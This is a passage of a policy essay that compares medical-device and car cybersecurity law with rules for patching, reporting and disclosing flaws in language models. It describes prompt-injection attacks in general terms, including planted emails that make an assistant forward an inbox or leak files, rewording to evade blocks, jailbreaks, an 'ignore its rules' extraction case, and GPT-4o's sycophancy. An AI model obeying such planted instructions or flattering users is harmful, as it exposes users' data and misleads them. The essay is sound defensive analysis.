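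A list of threats stays useful longer if its entries are worded broadly. An entry such as "accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source" covers attacks on language models that nobody had in mind when writing rules for cars, whereas an entry that described a particular jailbreak might be useless within weeks. A legislator could put the broad categories in the law and let an agency maintain the list of techniques, with a fixed schedule for reviewing it. Companies would then have to address the threats on the current list when they apply for approval and check their products against later additions.

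## Monitoring and patching after release

Some threats become known only after a product is approved, so regulators of medical devices and cars require companies to monitor products in use and repair the vulnerabilities they find. A company that hosts its own language model can monitor for attacks more easily than most device makers can. Repair is harder, because no patch permanently stops a model from following a stranger's instructions, while a patch can permanently close a network port on a medical pump.

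### The two speeds in section 524B

Congress set two patching requirements, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. A manufacturer must make patches available for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, it must do so "as soon as possible", without waiting for the next cycle. Neither requirement sets a deadline in days.

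The label "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" is misleading for the slower patching duty, because the FDA reads it to include some vulnerabilities whose risk is controlled, and the agency defines controlled risk as acceptable. In practice, the slower duty covers routine maintenance and the faster one covers flaws that could hurt patients.

The manufacturer proposes the length of its patching cycle and justifies it in the plan it submits before sale, so a reviewer can object to a slow cycle before any devices are sold. The FDA expects risk to be a main factor, so a surgical robot would normally need a shorter cycle than a connected thermometer. But the manufacturer should also consider that an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other devices on the network. The plan should also cover who is responsible, which sources they will monitor and how often, and how fast the company can deliver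 an update.

This duty only requires the company to make the patch available. Hospitals and patients still have to install it, and they may have good reasons to wait.

### Thirty days and sixty days

Numbers of days do appear in the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already on sale, and it would be easy to mistake them for legal deadlines. They are conditions for relief from a reporting rule. A federal regulation requires manufacturers to report certain corrections and removals of devices to the FDA, including those that deal with an uncontrolled security risk. The FDA does not intend to enforce that requirement if all of the following are true:

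1. Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event associated with the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning about it, the company tells its customers, identifies interim compensating controls, and plans how to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
3. Within 60 days, the company fixes the vulnerability, validates the change and distributes the fix.
4. The company actively participates in an information sharing analysis organization (ISAO), a body through which companies exchange news of threats, and gives it a copy of what it told customers.

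A company that distributes its fix on day 75 loses the relief and has to file a report, but it hasn't missed a statutory deadline. If section 524B covers the device, the company might also have to explain why day 75 was "as soon as possible". In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of an implanted heart device distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but still has to report because it doesn't belong to an ISAO. If a company does nothing, the FDA may go further and treat the device itself as violating the law.

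Companies that fix problems quickly and openly face less paperwork, which seems a sensible way to regulate repairs whose difficulty nobody can predict. But manufacturers decide whether a risk in their own product is controlled, and the scheme gives them a reason to say it is. A fix for a controlled risk is a routine update, which generally needs no such report and typically no new review. Two of the FDA's examples concern an unused communication port left open. In one, the device's design stops an intruder from installing software remotely, so the risk is controlled. In the other, nothing stops the intruder, so the 30-day and 60-day deadlines apply.

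### When a workaround counts as a fix

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, a compensating control can count as a remedy for an uncontrolled risk, sometimes a long-term one, if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level and doesn't introduce more risk than the original flaw did. The company also has to tell users what to do, and should consider whether they have the expertise to do it. A notice that describes the risk without giving users a way to reduce it to an acceptable level is an incomplete remedy.

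In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer has no patch ready and tells hospitals to disconnect a device from the network. The company concludes that this makes the risk controlled. But it decides that the device can't stay disconnected indefinitely, so it distributes a patch within the 60 days.

Section 524B seems less permissive of permanent workarounds than the 2016 scheme. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA interprets a patch under the statute as an action that "modifies device code to address a cyber risk". A manufacturer that relied on a hospital firewall might satisfy the 2016 scheme and still have to change the device's code on the regular cycle.

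That definition would work poorly in a rule for language models. Retraining changes the numbers inside a model but not its code, while adding a filter changes code but not the model. Removing an agent's permission to send files may change neither, though it could be the most effective repair of the three. The definition would have to depend on whether a change reduces risk, wherever in the product the company makes it.

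### Three measures of patching

The FDA recommends that manufacturers track at least three measures, or something equivalent, and include them in applications and in the annual reports that some devices require:

- the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that the company has patched;
- the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it;
- the time from the release of a patch to its installation on all devices in use, as far as the company knows.

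The Jeep recall shows why the time taken to offer a fix and the time taken to install it need to be separate. Fiat Chrysler took about 18 months from learning of the open port to offering owners a fix, and installation took another two years to reach 99%. A regulator who saw only the first delay would have missed more than half of the time that some cars were exposed.

The FDA asks for averages when there are several vulnerabilities, and averages can hide the worst cases. A company that patches nine flaws in 10 days each and a tenth in 400 days has an average of 49 days. The percentage patched can also mislead, because a company that looks for few flaws can easily patch all the ones it finds.

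For a hosted model, the installation time can be close to zero, but the percentage patched means very little because it depends on how the provider counts vulnerabilities. If every successful jailbreak is a separate vulnerability, the provider can block each reported text and claim 100%. If the vulnerability is the model's tendency to comply, the figure stays at 0%. A more useful measure would be how often new variants of a supposedly fixed attack succeed within, say, 30 days of the fix.

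### Updating 465,000 pacemakers

Some patches are risky enough that a patient might sensibly refuse them. In August 2017 the FDA announced an update to fix security flaws in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, by then part of Abbott. About 465,000 of the affected pacemakers were in the United States. Someone nearby with commercially available equipment could have used the flaws to drain a pacemaker's battery or change its pacing. The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way.

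Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. In the meantime the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The FDA's notice gave failure rates from the company's earlier updates. Multiplying them by 465,000 gives a rough idea of what would happen if everyone had the update:

| Outcome | Earlier rate | Expected number among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
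| Update incomplete, old software reloaded | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

Only fourteen pacemakers failed, but there were no known attacks. Publicity about the flaws, however, could have made attacks more likely. The FDA advised doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit and, for patients who depended on the pacemaker, to consider doing the update where temporary pacing was available. Even if Abbott and every doctor followed this advice exactly, many pacemakers would have stayed unpatched for months.

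### Devices that nobody can patch

Other devices cannot be adequately patched. In June 2019 the FDA warned about certain MiniMed insulin pumps because someone nearby could connect to them wirelessly and change their settings. The manufacturer, Medtronic, could not adequately fix the pumps with a software update. It had identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using them, and the remedy was to move those patients to newer models.

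The FDA's 2016 guidance applies to older devices like these, but it cannot make a pump able to accept updates. For new devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the whole route an update takes to reach the device, including any equipment they don't control. They should also tell users when support is likely to end. After that, security patches may stop while the device is still in use, and the risk to users can be expected to grow.

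The FDA calls this handover "risk transfer". It wants the manufacturer to work out the process beforehand and to consider whether the user can take on the role. A large hospital might isolate an unsupported pump on a separate network. A patient at home probably can't do that and may simply be left with the risk.

### Monitoring cars on the road

Carmakers have a longer duty, since R155 applies until the last vehicle of a type is off the road, which may be decades after production stops. UNECE's text requires them to monitor continually, including vehicles after their first registration, and to be able to detect threats and attacks from vehicle data and logs. They must also respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly over consent.

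At least once a year, the carmaker must report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority, including any new attacks, and confirm that the protections in its vehicles are still effective. The authority checks this information and can order the company to fix a protection that no longer works. A company whose reporting or response is inadequate may lose its certificate. The regulation does not define the "reasonable timeframe" for dealing with a threat, so an authority has to judge each case.

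The annual confirmation would be one of the most useful parts of R155 to copy. A language model provider would have to test its existing defences against current attackers and report the results, even if it had changed nothing. Once a year would not be often enough, given how quickly attacks improve. Monitoring should be easier than for cars, since a hosted model's inputs and outputs pass through the provider's own computers. But privacy limits apply too, and under some business customers' contracts the provider keeps no record of their conversations.

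### UN Regulation No. 156

A companion regulation, UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), covers the updates themselves. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). VCA lists 6 July 2022 as the date it first applied in the EU, to new vehicle types whose makers send out updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. It applied to all new types from July 2024.

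R156 requires an audited management system for updates, with a certificate that lasts up to three years. The 2021 text, in Glama's copy *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires the carmaker to identify the target vehicles before releasing each update and confirm that the update is compatible with their last known configuration. The carmaker must also determine whether the update affects any approved system or adds a function that the vehicle did not have at approval. It then records the update's purpose, whether the carmaker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

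Wireless updates have extra requirements. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The update can start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and to recover from a failure. If installing an update during a journey might be unsafe, the carmaker must show how it will prevent the vehicle from being driven during installation. The driver must be able to find out before an update what it will change, and afterwards whether it worked.

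Many vehicle types also carry an identification number for the software that matters to their approval, which an inspector can read through a standard port. The number has to change if a software modification leads to a new or extended approval. A language model provider can alter a filter or a hidden instruction without changing the product's name, so an outside tester may not know which version the results describe. A similar identifier for language models, updated whenever any security-relevant part of the product changes, would solve this fairly easily.

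Officials are still working out how approval should apply to a product that changes after sale. GlobalAutoRegs lists a November 2025 action plan to address the problem that vehicles must comply at specific later times as well as when they reach the market. It includes a numbering system for approvals that accounts for updates. A May 2026 proposal would let carmakers seek new approvals that distinguish the software in registered vehicles from the software in new ones.

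### More flaws to patch, and the cost of hurrying

The FDA wrote its 60-day condition in 2016, when people did most of the work of finding and exploiting flaws. AI now does some of that work. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on one of Anthropic's models in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear whether the model was better in practice at finding them. Even if AI found no additional flaws, faster exploitation would give manufacturers less time to patch known ones.

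Patching quickly also carries risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The Associated Press reported, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), that organisations were racing to patch flaws found by AI, and that such patching can cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed one of these outages, the security agency's, to such patching. But the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI.

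The case for patching at two speeds gets stronger as the number of flaws rises. A manufacturer that has to treat every flaw as an emergency will either skip tests or fall behind on the dangerous ones. The FDA also expects the company to validate each fix, to show that it works and to check that it does not create new risks. A law that shortened deadlines without protecting validation could cause the failures it was meant to prevent.

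### What changes when the provider hosts the model

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone without a recall, a USB drive or a visit to a clinic. If someone reports a dangerous jailbreak in the morning, the provider may be able to block the text of that jailbreak by the afternoon.

Providers often keep old versions of a model running because many business customers build products on a particular version and need time to test a replacement. An attacker can then choose the weakest version still available. The FDA warns device makers about a similar problem, in which an attacker reinstalls old software to bring back its flaws, and advises them to block such downgrades unless safety makes one absolutely necessary. A provider could follow that advice by ending access to versions with serious known weaknesses, though some customers' products would stop working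 properly.

Blocking one attack leaves its variants working, which is the bigger difficulty. Suppose a provider blocks an email that tells an assistant to forward the inbox "for a compliance audit". The attacker can rewrite the email as a request from the IT department, translate it, or move it to a calendar invitation. Each version exploits the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in the content it reads. By contrast, closing port 23 on the pump blocked every command an intruder could have sent through that port.

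Retraining covers more variants of an attack, but it can also change unrelated behaviour. OpenAI withdrew an ordinary update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too eager to please users, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The company began reversing the update three days after release. It could do so quickly because it hosts the model, but hosting also meant that the fault reached a very large number of people at once, which is an argument for releasing updates to a small share of users first.

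Applied literally, the faster duty in section 524B would also continue indefinitely. An email assistant's tendency to follow planted instructions is a known vulnerability, and in many settings it could cause an uncontrolled risk. Its provider would have to release a complete patch "as soon as possible", and that duty would remain until someone worked out how to make one. A more sensible rule would require patches for particular methods of attack and accept compensating controls, such as limits on what the assistant can do, for the underlying tendency.

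### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

OpenAI has described a process that comes close to continuous patching. It protects the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's browser, against prompt injection. As OpenAI explains it, the process has these steps:

1. A language model that OpenAI has trained as an attacker writes a malicious instruction to plant in a web page or email.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would respond, and gives the attacker a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
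3. The attacker revises the instruction and tries again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, makes it better at this over time.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that beat the current one. It also uses the records to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring.
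5. OpenAI releases the new version to users.

The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. Some of its attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. By December 2025, OpenAI had retrained the agent through one round of the loop and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also feed in techniques it sees real attackers use, so the loop combines monitoring with repair.

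OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders in finding attacks, because its attacker can read reasoning that the company does not show to users and can use a great deal of computing power. A device maker has no comparable way to generate thousands of realistic attacks on its own product and retrain the product to resist them. As a way of organising the work, this loop of attacking and retraining is probably better than anything the device rules require.

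It is much weaker as evidence of compliance. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped. The agent may also have learned to resist this attacker's usual methods more than prompt injection in general. Anthropic's results give some reason to worry about this, since Claude Fable 5.1 improved far more against a fixed set of attacks than against an adaptive attacker. A regulator could ask OpenAI to have a third party's attacker test each new version.

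### A patch that an inspector could check

For a pump, an inspector can try the old attack and see it fail. For a model, the old attack is almost the only one whose failure proves nothing, because the provider may have trained on that exact text. A legal definition could instead treat a change as a patch for a method of attack if it passes three tests:

1. After the provider has finished the new version, an independent tester creates fresh variants of the attack and adapts them to the new version's responses.
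2. The expected cost of a successful attack rises by at least a factor that the regulator set in advance.
3. Other known attacks do not become cheaper, and the model's performance on legitimate requests does not fall by more than a set margin.

Suppose that instructions hidden in calendar invitations succeed against an email assistant 5% of the time, and that each attempt costs an attacker 20 cents. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of one success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, or $0.20/0.05 = $4. If the new version cuts the success rate to 0.5%, the expected cost rises to $40.

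The tester needs many attempts to measure how much a patch has reduced an attack's success rate. If 5 out of 1,000 fresh attempts succeed, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.17%. Even if the old rate of 5% is exact, the average number of attempts needed per success may have risen by a factor of anywhere from four to thirty. The provider should get credit only for the fourfold increase, which also gives it a reason to pay for larger tests. The tester should report results for each scenario separately, since a low average success rate can hide one scenario in which the attack still works almost every time.

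The check on legitimate requests is at least as demanding. Suppose the old version handles 99% of them properly and the new one 98%. If each version gets different requests, a tester would need about 2,300 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. Without this check, a provider could stop the calendar attack by making the assistant ignore all invitations.

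Few providers could finish such tests within hours, and users shouldn't have to wait for them while an attack is under way. The FDA's 30- and 60-day deadlines suggest a two-stage rule. The provider would first quickly block the known attack text, warn deployers and tell them which permissions to restrict. The block would count only as an interim measure, however well it worked against the original text, and the provider would then have a longer period to show that it has a real patch. If it couldn't, the restrictions would become permanent for uses in which a successful attack could do serious harm.

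Because attackers keep improving, the provider would have to repeat the test as part of its monitoring, even for a patch that had passed.

### Approving updates in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans let a company make agreed updates to a device without a new application. A similar arrangement for language models would spare a provider from seeking approval each time it retrained a model. Congress authorised the plans in 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the same law that added section 524B. The FDA expects each plan to assess the benefits and risks of the changes it covers.

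The three tests for a patch could supply the acceptance criteria in a provider's plan, but they seem to need adjustment. A device maker can often use the same kind of test data for years because the disease doesn't change in response to the device, whereas attackers adapt to a model's defenses. If a plan specified the attacker at the time of approval, later tests would soon be too easy. The plan should instead specify a rule for choosing the attacker, such as using the strongest one available to an independent testing body that quarter.

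Small losses could also add up. If the plan lets each update reduce performance on legitimate requests by 0.5%, twenty updates that each use the full allowance will reduce it by about 9.5%, since 0.995^20 is about 0.905. Each version would still pass a comparison with the one before it. The plan should therefore also compare each new version with the one the regulator originally approved.

In an emergency, the provider might release a filter immediately and complete the tests within a few days, provided it withdraws the filter if it fails them. R156 requires a way to restore the previous version, which is a useful precedent. But restoring it would also reopen the weakness, so the provider would need another safeguard ready, such as temporarily stopping the agent from sending messages.

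### Weights that nobody can recall

All of this assumes the provider controls the running model. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. They can release a better version later, but they can't replace or delete the copies people already have, or watch those copies for attacks.

An open-weight model resembles the insulin pumps that Medtronic could not update, except that Medtronic could identify patients who might be using them and offer another pump. R156 requires a carmaker to list the target vehicles for every update. The publisher of an open-weight model usually has no list of who is running it, and people can copy and modify the model without telling anyone. Such a publisher could not calculate the FDA's measure of how long a patch takes to reach every device.

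How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. In a prompt injection, the person running the model is a potential victim and wants the fix. A company that uses an open-weight model to sort its email has good reason to install a better version or add a detector, just as a hospital has good reason to patch a pump. The model's publisher could therefore have duties like those of a device maker, such as stating how long it will support each version, warning about new attacks, and recommending compensating controls that deployers can apply.

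When a model's weights are public, a jailbreaker can run the model themselves and will keep the old version if a patch blocks the jailbreak. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing and remove any filter that runs beside it, so a duty to issue patches can't stop them. If a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, a regulator can act effectively only before the weights are public. The publisher would have to show that the model is acceptably safe even without its refusals and filters, whereas the provider of a hosted model could rely partly on its ability to repair them later.

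## Disclosing and reporting vulnerabilities

An independent researcher found the open port on Hospira's pump, and an outside firm found the one on the Jeep. Manufacturers often learn of flaws from outsiders like these, so device law has procedures for getting their reports to people who can act on them, preferably before an attacker finds the same flaw. AI companies have copied some of these procedures, but it is often unclear what counts as a single flaw in a language model, or when to publish it.

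### From a finder to a public catalogue

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and agrees with the company to publish it when the fix is released. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the text of section 524B as codified in the U.S. Code, requires manufacturers to include a procedure for this in the plan they submit before sale.

Congress didn't specify the steps for disclosing vulnerabilities, but the FDA's 2016 guidance refers manufacturers to two international standards. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers internal work, such as confirming the flaw and developing a fix. The FDA also wants the company to acknowledge each report within a set time. This is useful because a finder who hears nothing may decide to publish the flaw.

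The company should then check whether its other products, including those still in development, have the same flaw. If the flaw creates an uncontrolled risk, the company's early warning to customers should describe the flaw and its likely effects, list any compensating controls, and promise news of a fix or offer another way to reduce the risk.

Once a flaw is public, it normally gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international scheme that gives each vulnerability a single shared name. Hundreds of organisations can assign identifiers, including many software suppliers, which do so for their own products. The supplier gets the first chance to assign one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), if the supplier of a product with a public flaw refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body decides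 whether the flaw is real and, if so, has another organisation assign the identifier. A flaw should get an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It is much shorter than the list of CVE identifiers, since a flaw can have an identifier without anyone having exploited it. When CISA set up the catalogue in 2021, it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. A flaw qualifies only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and users can take a clear action against it.

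Such a list becomes more useful as reports multiply. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, for which more than 700 people registered. Participants described rising workloads, with many duplicate reports, false positives and flaws that an AI tool had made up. Several speakers argued that evidence of exploitation is a better guide to urgency than the number of flaws.

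AI companies are partly responsible for this increase. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let some of them assign identifiers to flaws they find in other companies' software. A person must validate each finding, and the AI company must notify the supplier before publishing. If the supplier assigns its own identifiers, the AI company may not assign them. The pilot covers AI companies as finders of flaws, so it does not establish how to handle flaws in their own models.

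### Information-sharing organisations

A flaw in one manufacturer's product may also exist in a competitor's, but companies have little reason to warn each other. In 2015 a US presidential order encouraged companies to form information sharing and analysis organisations (ISAOs). Members send what they know about flaws and attacks to the organisation, which analyses it and warns the others.

Companies may also worry that regulators or litigants will use their admissions against them. The FDA explains that members can ask for legal protection for what they share. Information that qualifies is exempt from freedom of information requests, regulatory use and civil litigation.

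Active membership is also one of the conditions for the FDA's relief from reporting certain security fixes. To decide whether a manufacturer is an active member, the agency considers whether:

1. the company belongs to an ISAO that shares vulnerabilities and threats affecting medical devices;
2. the ISAO has written policies on matters such as membership agreements and privacy;
3. the company shares information about vulnerabilities, including what it tells customers;
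4. the company has a written process for acting on what it receives, and can trace that information to its own risk assessments.

None of these tests sets a minimum for how much a company must share or how quickly it must share it. A manufacturer could probably pass by sharing little beyond the notices it already sends to customers. Still, the scheme costs the government almost nothing and gives a company a reason to join before it has a problem. Legislators could copy it for AI companies only if those companies first had a reporting duty from which they could be excused.

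### How soon officials must know

UNECE's R155 requires carmakers to report to the approval authority at least once a year, and more often "if relevant", but sets no deadline for reporting a particular attack. A carmaker that discovered an attack in February might therefore argue that it could wait until December to report it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much stricter. It covers most hardware and software products, but not the medical devices and cars that have their own EU rules. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

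| Stage | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | 24 hours after the company becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | 72 hours after the company becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Within a month |

Suppose the maker of a home router learned at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October that attackers were exploiting a flaw in it. The early warning would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a patch came out on 19 October, the final report would be due by 2 November.

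The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform. The report goes to a national incident response team and, in all but exceptional cases, to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. The national team then informs its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. It may delay this on security grounds, which is sensible because a collection of reports on unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

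The reporting duties also cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day (2026), although most of the act's other duties begin only in December 2027. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the reporting duties continue after a company stops supporting a product. The time limit for reporting starts when the company learns of the exploitation, even if from a customer complaint or a news story. But the company doesn't have to search its old products for problems, and it will have less to report if it doesn't.

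These deadlines would work poorly for a public chatbot. Attackers seldom exploit a new flaw in a router, but users of a popular chatbot may well find working jailbreaks every day. If each one started a 24-hour clock, officials would get a stream of reports they could do little with. The provider could instead report only the model's general tendency to give in to jailbreaks, but officials would already know about that. The final report on that tendency might never be due, because its deadline depends on a corrective measure that nobody has.

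A better trigger for reporting would be someone defeating a safeguard that the provider's risk assessment relies on. For example, if a provider had told a regulator that its filters stop universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, evidence that somebody had got past the filters would be worth reporting within a day.

### Legal protection for finders

Someone who looks for flaws without permission may violate computer-crime law, copyright law or a company's terms of service. Since May 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking statute. Exemptions from US copyright law also let researchers bypass some digital locks to test software. Neither measure stops a company from suing for breach of contract, so many companies publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow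 stated rules.

Researchers who test hosted language models depend more on such promises. Someone who buys a second-hand insulin pump can keep testing it even if the manufacturer objects, but testing a hosted model requires an account, which the provider can close. Repeatedly trying to get forbidden answers also looks like misuse, because researchers and attackers send the same prompts.

The protections also tend to cover security research, which may not include jailbreaking a model into producing racist advice. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and many co-authors, proposes that AI companies extend safe harbours to good-faith research on a much wider range of flaws. It also proposes standard report forms and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected.

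Even a generous safe harbour can't protect researchers from every legal risk. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that possessing sexual images of children may be illegal even as evidence that a model can make them. A researcher who saves the output to report it may be committing a crime that the AI company can't excuse. Only one of the 12 existing reporting systems they surveyed gave guidance on this.

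### What AI companies accept and pay for

The same survey covered 12 reporting systems, including forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as government agencies and public databases. Many AI researchers didn't know that the companies' forms existed. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and nine had some route to public disclosure. The systems also varied in scope. Google, for example, defined four kinds of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepted only three.

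Most forms also asked only for the model's name, not its exact version or how the finder accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need both details to reproduce a flaw.

OpenAI widened what it accepts in March 2026, when it launched a bounty programme that pays outsiders for useful reports of safety and abuse problems. The programme takes reports of serious risks even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). These risks include attacks in which planted text hijacks an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

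*OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, from the consultancy blog Gend, reports that OpenAI wants such hijackings to be reproducible at least half the time. Screening out flukes is reasonable, but this threshold would also exclude some dangerous attacks. If an email hijacks an assistant one time in ten, sending it to a thousand users would hijack about a hundred assistants. A threshold based on the expected number of victims would fit prompt injection better.

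OpenAI runs a separate, private programme on biological misuse that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, up from $25,000. The *AI Security Leaderboard* begins to rate safeguards as strong when an attack costs $5,000, a tenth of the current reward, so even a difficult search could be worthwhile. If nobody claims the reward, that will be modest evidence in the safeguards' favour, though the evidence would be stronger if anyone could take part.

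### Which AI flaws get an identifier

The CVE Program does not allow an organisation to refuse an identifier solely because a flaw involves AI. But the flaw must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, so an injected email that makes an assistant leak files can qualify. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method does not normally count, so a jailbreak that only gets past a content filter usually won't qualify. The security vendor Zafran attributes a similar distinction to the CVE Program's AI working group.

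The exclusion does not apply to a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". A finder could reasonably argue that this exception covers the detectors that Nasr and colleagues nearly always bypassed, though the makers would reply that those detectors still stop careless attackers.

Identifiers for AI flaws are no longer rare. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) mentioned only two for machine learning. By November 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page linked 29 to prompt injection alone. One of the latest is for OpsTree REMS, whose users could make its chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore its rules. Because the attacker is the user, this flaw is closer to a jailbreak than to an attack through instructions hidden in an email. It apparently received an identifier because the assistant revealed confidential information.

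CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is harder to get into, because a flaw needs both an identifier and a clear remedy. A jailbreak that criminals use every day could still be left out. The catalogue could include a prompt injection flaw in a particular product if users could address it by installing an update or switching off a feature.

### Counting attacks that have endless variants

Suppose three planted messages each make the same assistant leak a file. One is disguised as a legal notice, one is in French, and one arrives in a calendar invitation. To decide how many vulnerabilities these are, an organisation assigning CVE identifiers should consider whether they are "independently fixable", which roughly means that the company could fix one without fixing the others.

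The number of vulnerabilities depends on how the company fixes them. If it blocks known wordings, it can deal with each message separately, so there are three vulnerabilities and soon there will be thousands. Making the assistant ask before sending a file to a new address would deal with all three messages in one change, so they would count as one vulnerability. The CVE rules favour a single identifier when the count is uncertain. For prompt injection, this could mean one identifier for each safeguard that a product lacks, which would keep the numbers manageable and let users know what to look for in an update.

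The rules have another test for flaws in how one product uses another. If the underlying product can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, they all share one. An AI provider would say that its model can be used securely, because a deployer can restrict what the model may do. A deployer might answer that customers are paying for the model to read email from strangers and act on it, and that there is no secure way to let it do that.

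According to October 2025 minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the AI working group emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not in the models. Assigning CVE identifiers to applications puts pressure on the companies that can limit permissions, but it could also mean that the provider of an unusually weak model receives no identifiers while its customers receive many.

### A severity score of zero

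The CVSS severity scale combines how easily a vulnerability can be exploited with the effects of an attack on confidentiality (whether an attacker can read secret data), integrity (whether they can alter data) and availability (whether they can stop a system from working). The scale suits a hijacked email assistant reasonably well, since a leaked file is a loss of confidentiality.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) doesn't suit most jailbreaks, because it measures damage to computer systems and the information in them, not harm to people. A chatbot that gives a user a recipe for poison may reveal none of its provider's secrets, alter no data and keep working normally. CVSS would then rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as "none" and give the jailbreak a base score of 0, however dangerous the recipe is.

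A severity scale for jailbreaks would need to start from the harm to other people. It could then consider how much the answer adds to what the user could easily find elsewhere, and how much effort the jailbreak takes. People can disagree about how much an answer adds, as when Anthropic dismissed a researcher's Fable 5 outputs as general information from public sources. An independent assessor would be more credible than the finder, who may want a reward, or the provider, who may want to avoid a report.

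### One attack, several companies

The URGENT/11 flaws reached many manufacturers' devices through shared software, but an attack on language models can work against several companies' products even when they share no code. The CVE rules call for separate identifiers in that case, so the numbering would not show that the entries describe the same attack.

Someone who finds a vulnerability and wants to warn every affected developer has to send each one a separate report, on forms that range from 7 fields to 53. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. So a competitor may first learn of an attack from a social media post.

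FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to solve this. The finder fills in one form, which can require as few as six answers. The system then suggests which developers, agencies and databases should get the report, and sends it to those the finder chooses. It keeps no central copy by default, which reduces the risk that an attacker will steal a collection of unfixed flaws. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

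Telling more companies about a jailbreak also creates more chances for a leak, and some of them, such as publishers of open-weight models, may be unable to respond. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, it might be wise to send the working text only to providers that can block it and give everyone else a general warning.

### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fully fix

Coordinated disclosure normally ends when the fix is ready and the finder can publish. If no complete fix is coming, someone has to choose another endpoint. Security and machine learning researchers also have different disclosure customs. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes the security norm of telling the supplier first, notes that a researcher might instead post an attack on a widely used product overnight, and predicts that the two approaches will conflict.

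The best argument for publishing vulnerabilities is that people can protect themselves without a complete fix. The US government published its advisory on Hospira's pump before the patch had a release date, and hospitals could use it to isolate their pumps. A company that learns how planted emails hijack its assistant can take away the assistant's permission to send files. Publication also lets other developers test their own models and lets customers judge whether a provider's claims are true. Secrecy may protect nobody if attackers already share the method.

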